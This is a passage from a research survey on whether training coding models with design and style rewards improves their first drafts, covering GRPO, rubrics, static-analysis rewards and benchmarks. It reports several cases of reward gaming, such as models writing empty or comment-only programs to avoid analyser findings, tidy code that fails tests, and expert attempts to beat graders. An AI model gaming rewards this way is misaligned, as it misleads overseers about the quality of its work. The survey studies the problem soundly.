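All of these methods need a record of someone's opinion of a particular piece of code. But in reinforcement learning the model writes new code at every step, so developers have to turn the comment into a rule that can score drafts no reviewer has seen.

The comment has to be rewritten to apply to any draft, because "this handler" refers to only one. The criterion "the function contains no `try` block" would apply to any draft, but it would also fail a good one that catches the error, adds the file name to the message and raises it again. "If the file cannot be written, the caller receives an error" comes closer to what the reviewer meant. A test can check this by calling the function with an unwritable path, and a test takes less compute and is more reliable than a judge. Only comments that request behaviour-preserving changes, like the one about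 `LOG_WARNING()`, need a rubric and a judge that can read code.

Cognition trained its coding model SWE-1.5 on a mixture of such checks, using reinforcement learning on an open-source base. In *Introducing SWE-1.5* (October 2025), Teo, Jha and colleagues argue that when tests are the only reward, models have no incentive to write good code, and produce "AI slop" that is too long and overuses `try`–`catch` blocks. The swallowed exception is closely related to this overuse.

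Cognition's training tasks use three kinds of grader, and many use all three. Ordinary tests check correctness, rubrics check code quality and the approach taken, and an agent tries out the finished feature in a web browser. Senior engineers and open-source maintainers helped design the tasks. Human experts also tried to get past the graders without doing the work properly, which Cognition calls reward hardening. Teo and colleagues report that several rounds of this exposed many gaps in the tests and greatly reduced the number of bad solutions that passed, though they describe this as an early result.

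The SWE-1.5 announcement doesn't give weights for the three graders or report code quality before and after training. SWE-1.5 was a first attempt at a fairly small scale, and its developers say they expect stronger effects on code quality in later models. The announcement is therefore good evidence that a company has put design criteria into a training reward, but no evidence about what the model learned from them.

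The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. The reward for a rollout depends on the code's correctness, its succinctness and how well it follows software engineering principles. The team adds auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for clumsy use of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The report doesn't explain who or what scores the style, or how much that score affects the total reward.

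It does show how a complaint can turn into a reward. The team watched for unwanted habits during training and added rewards when needed. For example, it noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments. A human reviewer would object to such comments one pull request at a time, whereas a reward can penalize them in every later rollout.

### When every attempt passes the tests

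A common algorithm for using these rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, as Masud and colleagues describe it, compares several attempts at the same task with one another. If the rewards in a group are *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, the *advantage* of rollout *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes every piece of text that the model wrote in rollout *i* more probable if *A*ᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to its size. (Real implementations also limit how far one update can go.)

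Take four invented rollouts for `save_report`. All pass the test, so with a reward based on the test alone every advantage is zero, as with the four attempts at the `LOG_WARNING()` task. Now let the test supply half of the reward and an LLM judge's quality score the other half:

| Rollout | If the file can't be written | Quality score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Swallows the exception | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.26 |
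| B | Logs the error and carries on | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.63 |
| C | Raises the error, but duplicates an existing helper function | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| D | Raises the error and uses the existing helper | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.26 |

The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.158, which gives the advantages in the last column. This group previously provided no training signal, but it now makes the model less likely to swallow exceptions. Because the input contained only the task, the change applies to the model's first drafts.

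Such ties are common. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on SWE-bench tasks with eight rollouts per group. In 43.8% of the groups, all eight rollouts passed the tests or all eight failed. Rubric scores differed enough within 83.3% of these tied groups that the researchers could still train on them.

When every rollout in a group passes, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the quality score's weight. Let *w* be the share of the reward that comes from the quality score *q*. Each rollout's reward is then (1 − *w*) + *wq*. Subtracting the group mean leaves *w*(*q* − mean of *q*), and the standard deviation is *w* times that of *q*, so *w* cancels. A quality score that makes up 1% of the reward produces the same advantages as one that makes up 50%, so a developer can't limit the effect of design in these groups by giving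 it a small weight.

It also amplifies noise. If four rollouts are equally good but the judge scores them 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The gap between the highest and lowest advantage is larger than in the table, where the rollouts did differ in quality.

Cursor's team left out the division because, as the *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains, it hugely magnifies small differences in behaviour when every rollout in the group is equally correct. Without the division, the advantages in the table are −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and with a quality weight of 1% they shrink to between −0.004 and 0.004, so the weight has the effect the developer intended. Yao and colleagues also subtract only the mean, and they discard a group if the judge finds no material difference between the rollouts or if the rollouts' rubric scores are too close together.

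A second danger is that good style could make up for code that doesn't work. If tests and style each count for half the reward, a very well-written rollout that fails the tests scores 0.5, the same as a very badly written one that passes. Masud and colleagues recommend keeping rewards for preferences secondary and, where possible, giving them only when the code works. If rollout D had failed the tests and scored zero under that rule, the rewards would be 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0. The mean would drop to 0.55, leaving rollout A, with its swallowed exception, about 0.15 standard deviations above average. Training would then make that fault slightly more likely. This may be reasonable for a model that often fails the tests, but it means that the clearest training signal about design comes from tasks the model can already do.

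The method also can't teach a solution that never appears in the model's rollouts. If all four rollouts swallow the exception, they all score 0.2 and every advantage is zero again. Fine-tuning on the revised code avoids this limit because a reviewer or an author can supply an answer that the model would not have generated.

### Why many rubrics leave design out

Rubrics like FrontierCode's take people a long time to write, so researchers have had language models write rubrics. In three papers from 2026, very little of the rubric is about design, although a rubric for code might seem a natural place for a reviewer's views on it.

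Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a repository and write criteria for one task, each with a weight *w* of 1, 2 or 3. A judge then marks each criterion as met (*s* = 1) or unmet (*s* = 0) for a given patch, and the patch scores

*S* = Σ*ws* / Σ*w*.

The criteria have four headings: whether the edits are small, local and sufficient; whether the patch does what the issue requests; whether it avoids cheating and needless disruption, such as weakened tests or mass renaming; and whether it should run as intended. The swallowed exception could come under the last. Naming, duplication and module boundaries have no heading of their own, and a patch that moves code to a better place may even score lower on scope.

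The paper suggests that such rubrics could serve as training rewards, but its main experiment uses them to choose among finished patches. Qwen3-32B made 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. Patches chosen at random resolved 22.6% of the tasks, those with the highest rubric scores resolved 40.6%, and a perfect choice would have resolved 51.4%. In all three figures, a task counts as resolved if the patch passes the tests, so the experiment measures how well a rubric predicts test results.

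Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) adapted the method in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* to evaluate patches rather than choose among them. They did not train a model on the scores. They instructed the rubric writer to use only criteria that any correct implementation could meet, and not to prescribe a location or approach unless the issue requires it. Criteria about extras such as tests and changelog entries can have only the lowest weight.

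A project's history contains one solution to each issue, but there may be many others, and an evaluator shouldn't fail a patch for being different. That risk remains even with the instruction in place. The human-written reference patches averaged only 0.814 against the rubrics for their own tasks, and they lost most on criteria about which files and symbols to change. Raghavendra and colleagues had seen the same weakness when they used GPT-5 to examine patches that passed the tests but got low rubric scores. It classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful and 46% as not useful, in some cases because they demanded one particular fix. Most of the useful criteria concerned a missed root cause or an unhandled edge case, which are closer to bugs than to design.

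Model-written rubrics also vary, which is a further reason for caution. When Gerek and colleagues generated three separate rubrics for each of 100 tasks, scores for the same patch differed by about 0.11 on average. Repeated judgements against a single rubric were about four times as consistent. Anyone using such rubrics in GRPO should therefore score all the rollouts in a group against the same one, or the advantages will partly reflect which rubric was used for each rollout.

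Yao and colleagues exclude design more openly. They instruct the model that writes the rubrics, but not the one that applies them, to avoid "standalone style rubrics for DRYness, helper extraction, formatting, comments, or cleanup". DRY ("don't repeat yourself") is the usual objection to duplicated code. The model may include such details only where the diff shows a concrete risk to behaviour, compatibility or maintainability that affects the outcome of the task. This fits their purpose, which is to predict from an unfinished rollout whether it will eventually pass the tests. In their analysis of 1,891 criteria, code quality and maintainability received 0.47% of the total weight, compared with 9.48% for submitting the patch in the right format.

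The procedure for selecting the rubrics used in training also favored agreement with the tests. A stronger model proposed criteria after seeing which past rollouts had done well on the tests. The researchers kept a criterion only if it made the rubric's ordering of rollouts agree better with the test results, then searched for the weights that gave the closest agreement. Gerek and colleagues likewise used test verdicts to tune the prompt for their rubric writer.

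Following a design comment changes no existing test result, so a criterion based on one can help predict those results only by coincidence, for instance if models that swallow exceptions also tend to make other mistakes. Otherwise the criterion looks like noise, and any procedure that selects for agreement with tests will tend to remove it. For example, Gerek and colleagues' criteria on needless disruption, used alone, ranked a passing patch above a failing one only 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Each of the other three groups of criteria did so about 76% or 77% of the time. Tidiness is a poor predictor of test results because a tidy patch may not fix the bug, but it can still matter to a maintainer.

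All of these rules would count against the FrontierCode blocker for `LOG_WARNING()`, which prescribes one way of writing a multi-line warning when another prints the same text. A rubric writer told to accept any correct implementation would probably leave it out. The maintainer who wrote it could defend it by explaining how the project is likely to change, but neither the issue nor the tests record that. Leaving such criteria out of model-written rubrics avoids many false objections, but it also removes the reason for adding a rubric to the reward in the table above. If no criterion separates the rollout that duplicates the helper from the one that reuses it, they get the same score, and training doesn't favor either.

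## Does training on design and style feedback change how a model writes code?

Training on automated measures of code quality changes a model's first drafts, sometimes a lot. For example, a model that rarely adds type annotations to its functions can learn to add them nearly every time. It is much less clear that such training improves design. Most experiments measure the result with the same tool that supplied the reward, and the most careful study that also used independent measures found almost no improvement on them.

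None of these experiments used comments written by human reviewers. Scores from LLM judges are the closest substitute, because a judge can apply a criterion stated in the reviewer's own words. Nearly all the controlled results, however, come from static analysis, a less close substitute in which a program reports violations of fixed rules without running the code.

### Human comments: the missing experiment

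No published controlled study appears to have trained a model on human design comments and then measured the code it writes before any review. Researchers usually use human comments to train models for review tasks instead. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) describes the standard approach, which is to train a model on pairs of code changes and reviewer comments so that it learns to write the comments. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) improves a dataset of such comments and tests it on two tasks, writing comments and refining code in response to them. A model could improve at both tasks without any change in the code it writes before review.

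Raw review comments may also be poor training material. *CRScore++* (Kapadnis, Naik and Rosé, 2025) fine-tuned two small Qwen models on comments scraped from open-source reviews, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to rate the reviews the models wrote. Comprehensiveness scores fell from 0.43 to 0.10 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.41 to 0.12 for the 7-billion-parameter one. When the models instead learned from reviews that GPT-4o mini had written with the help of static analysis, the scores rose to 0.59 and 0.56. That rise may be inflated, because GPT-4o mini was rating models trained on its own reviews. The fall may be exaggerated too, since human reviewers often leave one short remark about one line, which a comprehensiveness score penalises. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training on more human comments makes a model better.

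Some work on training signals comes close to the missing experiment. But Chen and colleagues used human feedback on programs that had failed tests, and neither the Qwen team (for Span-KTO) nor Cognition (for SWE-1.5) reported whether design improved.

*Themis* (2026) trains reward models partly on pairs of code from GitHub commits that describe a stylistic improvement, after several language models have checked the pairs. These pairs record what programmers chose to change, which is fairly close to what reviewers ask for. But a reward model only scores code. To find out whether this feedback changes how a model writes code, someone would still have to train a coding model with the reward model and examine its drafts.

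A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers could collect pull requests that reviewers criticised only for their design, then fine-tune one copy of a model on the revised diffs and another on the original diffs. Both copies would write first drafts for new tasks in other repositories, and maintainers would compare the drafts without knowing which copy wrote them. Because both copies would have trained on the same tasks, a consistent preference would be good evidence that the model had learned something from the revisions.

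### Judges that grade their own pupils

*Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, includes a reward from an LLM judge with seven criteria. One, with a weight of 0.15, is whether the final patch is minimal, fixes the root cause and stays within files that the agent has read. The other six, with a combined weight of 0.85, concern how well the agent checked its own work. The judge's scores for both the patch and self-checking rose during training.

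Such a rise shows that the training worked in the narrow sense that the model produced more of whatever the judge rewards. It would be evidence of better patches if a second judge, or preferably a maintainer, had played no part in the reward and agreed that the patches were better.

A judge can also reward things that usually accompany good design but are easy to add to bad code. *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), a dataset of LLM judgements about code, defines readability to include documentation and in-line comments as well as structure. A model trained on such judgements could raise its score by writing a neat description above a badly organised function.

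The same alternative explanation applies to static analysis. A model may learn the surface markers that a grader looks for, such as type hints and docstrings (descriptions at the start of a function), without learning to organise code better. These markers can be useful, and reviewers do ask for them, but a model that has learned only the markers would still duplicate helper functions and put code in the wrong module.

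### Robeyns and Aitchison: a reward for fewer findings

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) reports the clearest small experiment on first drafts. Robeyns and Aitchison combined existing Python analysis tools with their own checks in a program that looks for maintainability, security, performance and reliability problems. It detects some of the problems reviewers object to, including unused code, overly complex functions and empty `except` clauses, so it should catch the swallowed exception in `save_report`. It has no rule about whether a call site should rely on `LOG_WARNING()` returning the standard-error stream.

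Each finding has a severity with a weight: 0.5 for "info", 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If *W* is the sum of the weights of all findings, the quality reward is

*r*_quality = 1 / (1 + *W*).

Two medium findings and one high finding give *W* = 2.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 10 and a reward of about 0.09. A program with no findings gets a reward of 1.

The reward rises fastest when a program is almost clean. Removing the only info-level finding from an otherwise clean program raises the reward from 0.67 to 1, while removing a critical finding from a program with *W* = 30 raises it from 0.032 to 0.048. A model therefore gains much more by fixing the last trivial finding than by fixing a serious fault in bad code, whereas a sensible reviewer would put the serious fault first.

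The full reward for a rollout is

0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality,

where the format score checks that the answer contains one properly marked block of code, and correctness is the share of tests passed. Robeyns and Aitchison trained three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters using GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at one task. The control models had the same training without the quality reward. The data consisted of 200 Python problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated, because the usual benchmark problems were too simple and self-contained to show many differences in quality. On held-out problems, the results were:

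| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with quality reward | Correctness, control | Correctness, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

The models saw only the problem, with no comments, so these are differences in first drafts. Quality rose for all three models, though only slightly for Llama. The table has no error bars, so small differences could be due to chance.

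OLMo's correctness fell by more than a quarter, from 0.305 to 0.217. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that functional correctness did not suffer, but that is true only of the other two models. The reward weights may explain the fall. A program that passes every test but has one medium finding scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3.5 = 0.64, while a clean program that fails every test scores 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70. A weak model that often can't solve the problem can therefore score well by writing tidy code that doesn't work.

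They also report a higher total reward for every model, but the control totals can't come from the same formula. OLMo's control scores for correctness and quality would contribute 0.092 and 0.396, or 0.487 together, before any credit for format, yet its reported total is only 0.410. The rises in total reward therefore shouldn't count as evidence of improvement, though the quality scores can.

Robeyns and Aitchison checked whether people agreed with the analyser. They showed expert annotators 159 pairs of solutions, one from each version of Qwen, in random order and without labels. The annotators picked the solution they thought was of higher quality, and they chose the one from the version trained for quality 78.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is the best evidence that the quality reward improved something a person would notice.

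It doesn't show what they noticed. One of the paper's examples, condensed here, is a function that adds up the elements of a list whose positions are Fibonacci numbers. The control model wrote, in essence:

```python
import math

def solution(data):
    positions = fibonacci_below(len(data))
    total = 0
    for i in positions:
        try:
            total += data[i]
        except IndexError:
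            continue
    return total
```

The model trained for quality wrote:

```python
def solution(data: list[int]) -> int:
    if not data:
        return 0
    positions = fibonacci_below(len(data))
    return sum(data[i] for i in positions)
```

The second version looks better than the first, but it is only partly better. Every position is below the length of the list, so the `try` block in the first version can never catch anything. Removing it is the same kind of improvement as removing the useless `StringUtils.defaultString` call in Jenkins. But the new check for an empty list is also useless, because the sum of no elements is already 0. The second version also drops an unused `math` import and adds type hints. The analyser reports unused imports and missing annotations, and a human annotator can easily see both.

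The annotators may also have preferred code that worked. Qwen's solutions passed 69% of the tests with the quality reward and 57% without it, and the annotators could have noticed some of the bugs. A stricter test would use only pairs in which both programs pass, and remove type hints and docstrings before annotators see the code. If the preference remained, it would be hard to attribute to surface markers.

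A static analyser can also reward correctness, which makes these results harder to interpret. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained code models that generate text by gradually filling in a masked sequence. One model, DiffuCoder, solved 67.1% of HumanEval problems when a Pylint score replaced the tests in its reward, up from 53.9%. Pylint, one of the tools in Robeyns and Aitchison's analyser, reports undefined names and unreachable code as well as poor style, so a model can raise its "quality" score by making fewer ordinary mistakes.

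### REAL: large gains from a type checker

A larger experiment, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, shows how completely a model can adopt a rule that its reward enforces. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, call their method REAL. (This is a different paper from *Before the Rollout Ends*, whose first author is also called Yao.) Its reward is

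α × quality + (1 − α) × correctness.

Quality is 1 if the analysis finds no defects and 0 otherwise. Correctness is the share of tests passed, and α sets the balance between quality and correctness. Code that doesn't run gets −1.

For maintainability, the analysis is MyPy, a program that checks Python's type annotations. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on 2,038 programming problems and tested them on 519 others. They compared REAL with the untrained model, a prompt that asked for maintainable code, and supervised fine-tuning on maintainable solutions. They also trained with each half of the reward alone. The results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, were:

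| Method | Passes the tests | Passes MyPy | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Prompt asking for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| Reward for tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Reward for quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| REAL (both rewards) | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Training on tests alone did not change the MyPy score. Adding the quality reward raised it to 92.3% without reducing correctness, and the model again saw only the problem before writing. This is probably convincing evidence that a style reward can change first drafts.

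The training, though, may mostly have taught the models to add type annotations. MyPy reports functions with no annotations, and the untrained models evidently left many out. It also reports real inconsistencies, such as dividing a value annotated as text, but it doesn't check whether a function does too much or repeats code from elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the score to 86.9%, which suggests that models can easily learn to annotate by imitation. Prompting an untrained model to annotate every function, or adding the annotations afterwards with a tool, would have been a useful comparison. If either came close to 92%, the training would have taught little besides annotation.

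When the smallest model was trained on the quality reward alone, its code passed MyPy 99.8% of the time but passed the tests only 4.4% of the time, down from 19.7% without training. In early experiments on another dataset, models learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no defects to find. A design reward therefore needs to be paired with a correctness reward.

The security results are harder to explain as surface markers. In SafeSQL, one of the paper's benchmarks, the model writes programs that query a database with user-supplied values. If a program pastes those values into the query, a malicious user can insert their own commands, which is called SQL injection. The safe method passes the values separately from the query. Ordinary tests return the same results either way, so a reviewer's request for the safe method is an untested-behaviour comment.

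Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote code that the injection detector accepted on 88.2% of the 85 test tasks. Training on correctness alone reduced this to 5.9%, or five tasks. Training with both rewards raised it to 100%. Correctness was then 85.9%, compared with 87.1% for the correctness reward alone, a difference of one task. The smaller models showed the same pattern. Pasting in the values is presumably the easiest way to get the right answer, and the correctness reward reinforced it. In this case, outcome supervision made the untested behaviour much worse, and feedback about how the code worked prevented that.

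The model can't get this benefit by adding a label to otherwise unchanged code, because passing the values separately changes how the program handles them. However, the same detector supplied the reward and graded the final programs, and it uses heuristics to classify inputs as safe or unsafe.

### Kadam: measures that the reward didn't use

The best check on surface markers is *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a single-author preprint that combines a review of 628 studies with new experiments. Only 70 of those studies measured any aspect of quality besides the one they were trying to improve. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), found that researchers often assess maintainability with static analysis and seldom follow the code through long-term maintenance.

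Kadam trained two of Google's open Gemma 4 models, with 31 and 26 billion parameters, using a reward like REAL's: the code had to pass its tests and have no findings from static analysis. The comparison gave the trained and untrained models the same budget of four attempts at each problem. A program then ranked the attempts that passed the visible tests by the number and severity of their findings, and kept the best. Kadam measured the results in several ways that neither the reward nor the ranking used:

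| Measure | 31B, untrained | 31B, trained | 26B, untrained | 26B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines (static analysis) | 19.23 | 12.93 | 20.65 | 13.96 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 8.86 | 8.39 | 9.91 | 9.37 |
| LLM judge's score for readability and maintainability, 1 to 5 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |

The measure in the table's first row, which overlaps with the reward, fell by about a third for both models. Differences in cognitive complexity, which estimates how hard a function is to follow from its branches and nesting, were within the margin of error. So was the change in the judge's score for the larger model. The smaller model's score improved by more than could easily be chance, and a judge from another company showed the same pattern, with only one of the two models improving.

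Two people also rated a sample of the programs. Averaged over both models, the trained versions scored 0.07 points higher on the five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. Across the whole sample, programs with fewer static-analysis issues usually had much higher ratings, yet training removed a third of the issues and barely changed the ratings. Careful code tends to have few issues, so the issue count is a good guide to quality as long as no one is trying to reduce it. But a model trained to reduce the count could remove issues without becoming careful in other ways.

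These results don't rule out a modest improvement in design. The 440 sampled programs were spread across four models and many techniques, so the human comparison for this training method probably includes only about twenty programs from trained models. Kadam was one of the two raters. A fall of less than about 10% in the complexity of the larger model's code would have been within the margin of error. Because the ranking step also chose cleaner code from the untrained model, the difference between single first drafts could be larger than the difference in the table.

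*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested maintainability by building further tasks on top of existing code, and found that agents' code was generally a worse foundation than people's. Complexity and length did not fully explain the difference, which suggests that a reward based on those two measures would leave some of the problem unsolved.

### Cosine's attempt to reward fit with the codebase

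The rewards above mostly depend on the program alone, but reviewers often object to how a change fits into the surrounding code. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes an attempt to train for this fit. Cosine, which sells a coding agent, produced its model Lumen Outpost by applying reinforcement learning to the open model Kimi K2.6.

The training penalised needless complexity, unused code, departures from local conventions and new code that duplicated an existing utility. These penalties reduced the reward even when the code worked. The training rewarded small patches, reuse of existing abstractions and agreement with the surrounding architecture. Cosine graded each edit inside a reconstruction of its codebase, because a function that looks good alone may duplicate one elsewhere in the codebase.

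Cosine claims an improvement of 5.6 percentage points, a relative gain of about 28%, over Kimi K2.6 on a benchmark called Slop-Bench. That implies a rise from roughly 20% to 25.6%. But the post doesn't explain what Slop-Bench measures, who or what grades it, or whether its criteria overlap with the reward. It also doesn't include a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the quality penalties.

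That missing control matters because models that are better at coding tend to write cleaner code anyway. Across thirteen current models, Kadam found a correlation of −0.96 between success on recent programming contests and the number of maintainability issues. If Cosine's training made the model better at coding in general, its design score might have risen even without the penalties. The signals Cosine describes are closer to a reviewer's concerns than type annotations are, and a model couldn't satisfy the reuse signal by adding a marker. But a single unexplained score can't show whether the model learned to reuse code.

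### Other languages and opposite conventions

If a model has learned something about design, some of it should carry over to languages that the training didn't include. Robeyns and Aitchison and REAL's maintainability experiment used only Python, so Java would be a good test of what their models learned. Java already requires types in function declarations, so a habit of adding type hints wouldn't help there, but a habit of writing short functions without duplicated logic still would.

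Something similar has worked for models that write reviews. Kapadnis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Python alone, and its reviews scored 0.69 for comprehensiveness on Python, 0.67 on Java and 0.65 on JavaScript. The untrained model scored about 0.4 on all three. This suggests that a model can learn to mention problems in languages it wasn't trained to review, although the scores came from GPT-4o mini, which was also the model's teacher. The model may still write code with those problems, because a fixed reward for comments may teach it to point them out without teaching it to avoid them.

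Conventions that differ between projects are a harder problem, because a habit learned from one project can be wrong for another. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) puts the rate of style revisions in agents' pull requests at 23.4% and the rate of refactoring at 27.1%. It attributes these revisions partly to training on many codebases with conflicting conventions, which leaves agents unable to infer which conventions a given project follows. Further training on one team's comments could make this worse. REAL's reward favours annotations in every project, including those whose maintainers have decided against them.

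In principle, training can teach a model to look at the surrounding code and follow whatever convention it finds. That would require examples from projects with different conventions, with enough of each project in the input for the model to tell the conventions apart. Researchers could test this by giving one model similar tasks in two repositories, such as one that raises exceptions and one that returns error codes, and checking whether it follows each repository's convention. No published training study seems to have included this test.

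Developers can also give a model the conventions while it is working. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that collects a project's written and unwritten rules, checks them against its code and history, and gives them to an agent. On 121 tasks, all three coding models tested did better on the paper's measures of norm-following with RepoNorm than with general project documentation. They also solved between 5.8 and 9.1 percentage points more tasks than they did without any help, though these differences weren't statistically significant. RepoNorm leaves the model's weights unchanged, so these results aren't evidence about the effects of training. But it has an advantage over training for rules that vary between projects, because a maintainer can change a rule without retraining the model.

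Correcting a model for swallowing exceptions and choosing vague names may not make it more careful about norms that no comment mentioned. In Kadam's experiment, the nearest test of this, the improvement was mostly limited to measures that overlapped with the reward.

There is indirect evidence that narrow training on code can have much broader effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security, so it was apparently related to what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. Comments on naming and duplication imply little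 or nothing about intentions. The result therefore makes it plausible that design feedback could have broad effects, but gives no reason to expect better architecture to be one of them.

### When a model has to extend its own code

Studies that score one program per task can't measure how much harder bad design makes it to change the code later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 problems that grow in stages, 196 in all. An agent starts each problem with an empty folder, writes a program, and then has to extend it to meet each new specification. In one problem, it builds a tool for searching Python files, which must later handle other languages. If the agent scattered assumptions about Python through its first version, it then has to remove them or work around them.

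The benchmark's main measure of design is *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complex functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, written *CC*, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every extra branch. The "mass" of a function *f* is

mass(*f*) = *CC*(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*),

and erosion is the total mass of functions with *CC* above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. Take a program that has one function with 100 lines and a *CC* of 20, and ten small ones with 9 lines and a *CC* of 3. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 90 between them, so erosion is 200/290, or 69%.

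Erosion averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for 473 human-written Python repositories. It rose over the stages in 77% of the agents' attempts and over time in 53% of the human repositories. In one attempt, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the repeated logic into a helper.

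Orlanski and colleagues tested prompts, not training. One of their prompts listed specific habits of wordy and over-engineered code that the agent should avoid:

| Model | Erosion, ordinary prompt | Erosion, prompt against bad habits | Stages fully solved, ordinary prompt | Stages fully solved, prompt against bad habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
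| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The instructions made the code much less eroded on average, but as the program grew, the code still got worse for two of the three models, and only GPT-5.4 ended with better code than it started with. The effect also depends on the instructions. When Kadam made a general request for quality and allowed a single attempt, all four models produced more maintainability issues, so a detailed list of faults may be more useful than asking for good code.

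This suggests that training a model to write better first drafts won't necessarily slow the decay of its code. A model trained on design feedback might start from a cleaner program, as these agents did with the prompt, and still add each new feature to the nearest function. None of the rewards that Robeyns and Aitchison, Yao and colleagues or Kadam used scored a program that the model later had to extend. Cosine's penalty for duplicating existing code is more relevant, but Cosine published no results for repeated extension. Kimi K2.6, the model Cosine started from, had plenty of room to improve, since it had the highest share of redundant code of the fifteen models on SlopCodeBench.

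Part of the decay may come from agents reading less of the existing code. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents through a series of tasks in real repositories. On average, they read 83.6% of the relevant existing code on the first turn but only 35.4% by the fifth. An agent can't reuse a helper function if it hasn't opened the file that contains it, however strongly its training favours reuse. Feedback on the finished diff would penalise the duplicated function but wouldn't indicate that the agent should have looked for the original, although the agent might learn to do so by trial and error during reinforcement learning.

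Repeating the feedback seems to help. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent received a report on the complexity of the functions it had just changed before it took its next turn. Erosion fell, and the code remained as correct as before. In a control condition, the agent got only a reminder, so the measurements themselves seem to have made a difference. But those reports, like a reviewer's comments on an ordinary pull request, were part of the model's input. They improved the program without changing the model's weights, so the model would begin its next project with the same habits.

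## Is a comment on finished code supervision of process or of outcome?

When a reviewer objects to the design of an agent's code, the feedback is closer to outcome supervision than to process supervision, because the reviewer judges the submitted code and usually hasn't seen how the agent produced it. Someone might still call it process supervision because the objection is about how the program works inside. The label matters because the best-known experiments on process supervision come from mathematics, where a model's written working is both what it submits and its record of how it reached the answer. A coding agent's submitted code is separate from the record of how the agent wrote it.

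### What the program does, how it is built and how the agent worked

Suppose an agent rewrites `save_report`, which saves a report to a file. One reviewer might object that the function loses the report when the disk is full, which is a complaint about what the program does. Another might object that the function repeats code from an existing helper, which is about how the program is built. A third might object that the agent never searched for a helper before writing its own code, which is about how the agent worked.

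Tests check what the program does in the situations somebody thought to test. Review comments that ask for changes that preserve behaviour, like the one about `LOG_WARNING()`, concern how the program is built. Judging how the agent worked generally requires seeing its trajectory.

By contrast, a comment about behaviour that the tests don't cover is about what the program does, even if the reviewer found the fault by reading the code. The hardest comments to classify as supervision of process or of outcome are therefore those that ask for changes that preserve the program's behaviour.

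Doing well on one of the three doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. An agent can investigate a bug carefully and then write a clumsy fix, or cheat and hand in an elegant one.

### The case for process: a program is a list of steps

In *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), a post for the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun distinguish trusting a system because it has performed well so far from trusting it because its structure makes sense, whether or not anyone has seen it perform. One of their examples of the second is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because its plan and parts were well understood. Another is an algorithm, which programmers expect to do what they intend because they can reason about what each function and line does and how the pieces fit together.

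By this standard, the `LOG_WARNING()` comment is process supervision. The maintainer objected to a step even though the output was right, and could reject the code by reading it, without waiting for a warning to end up in the wrong place.

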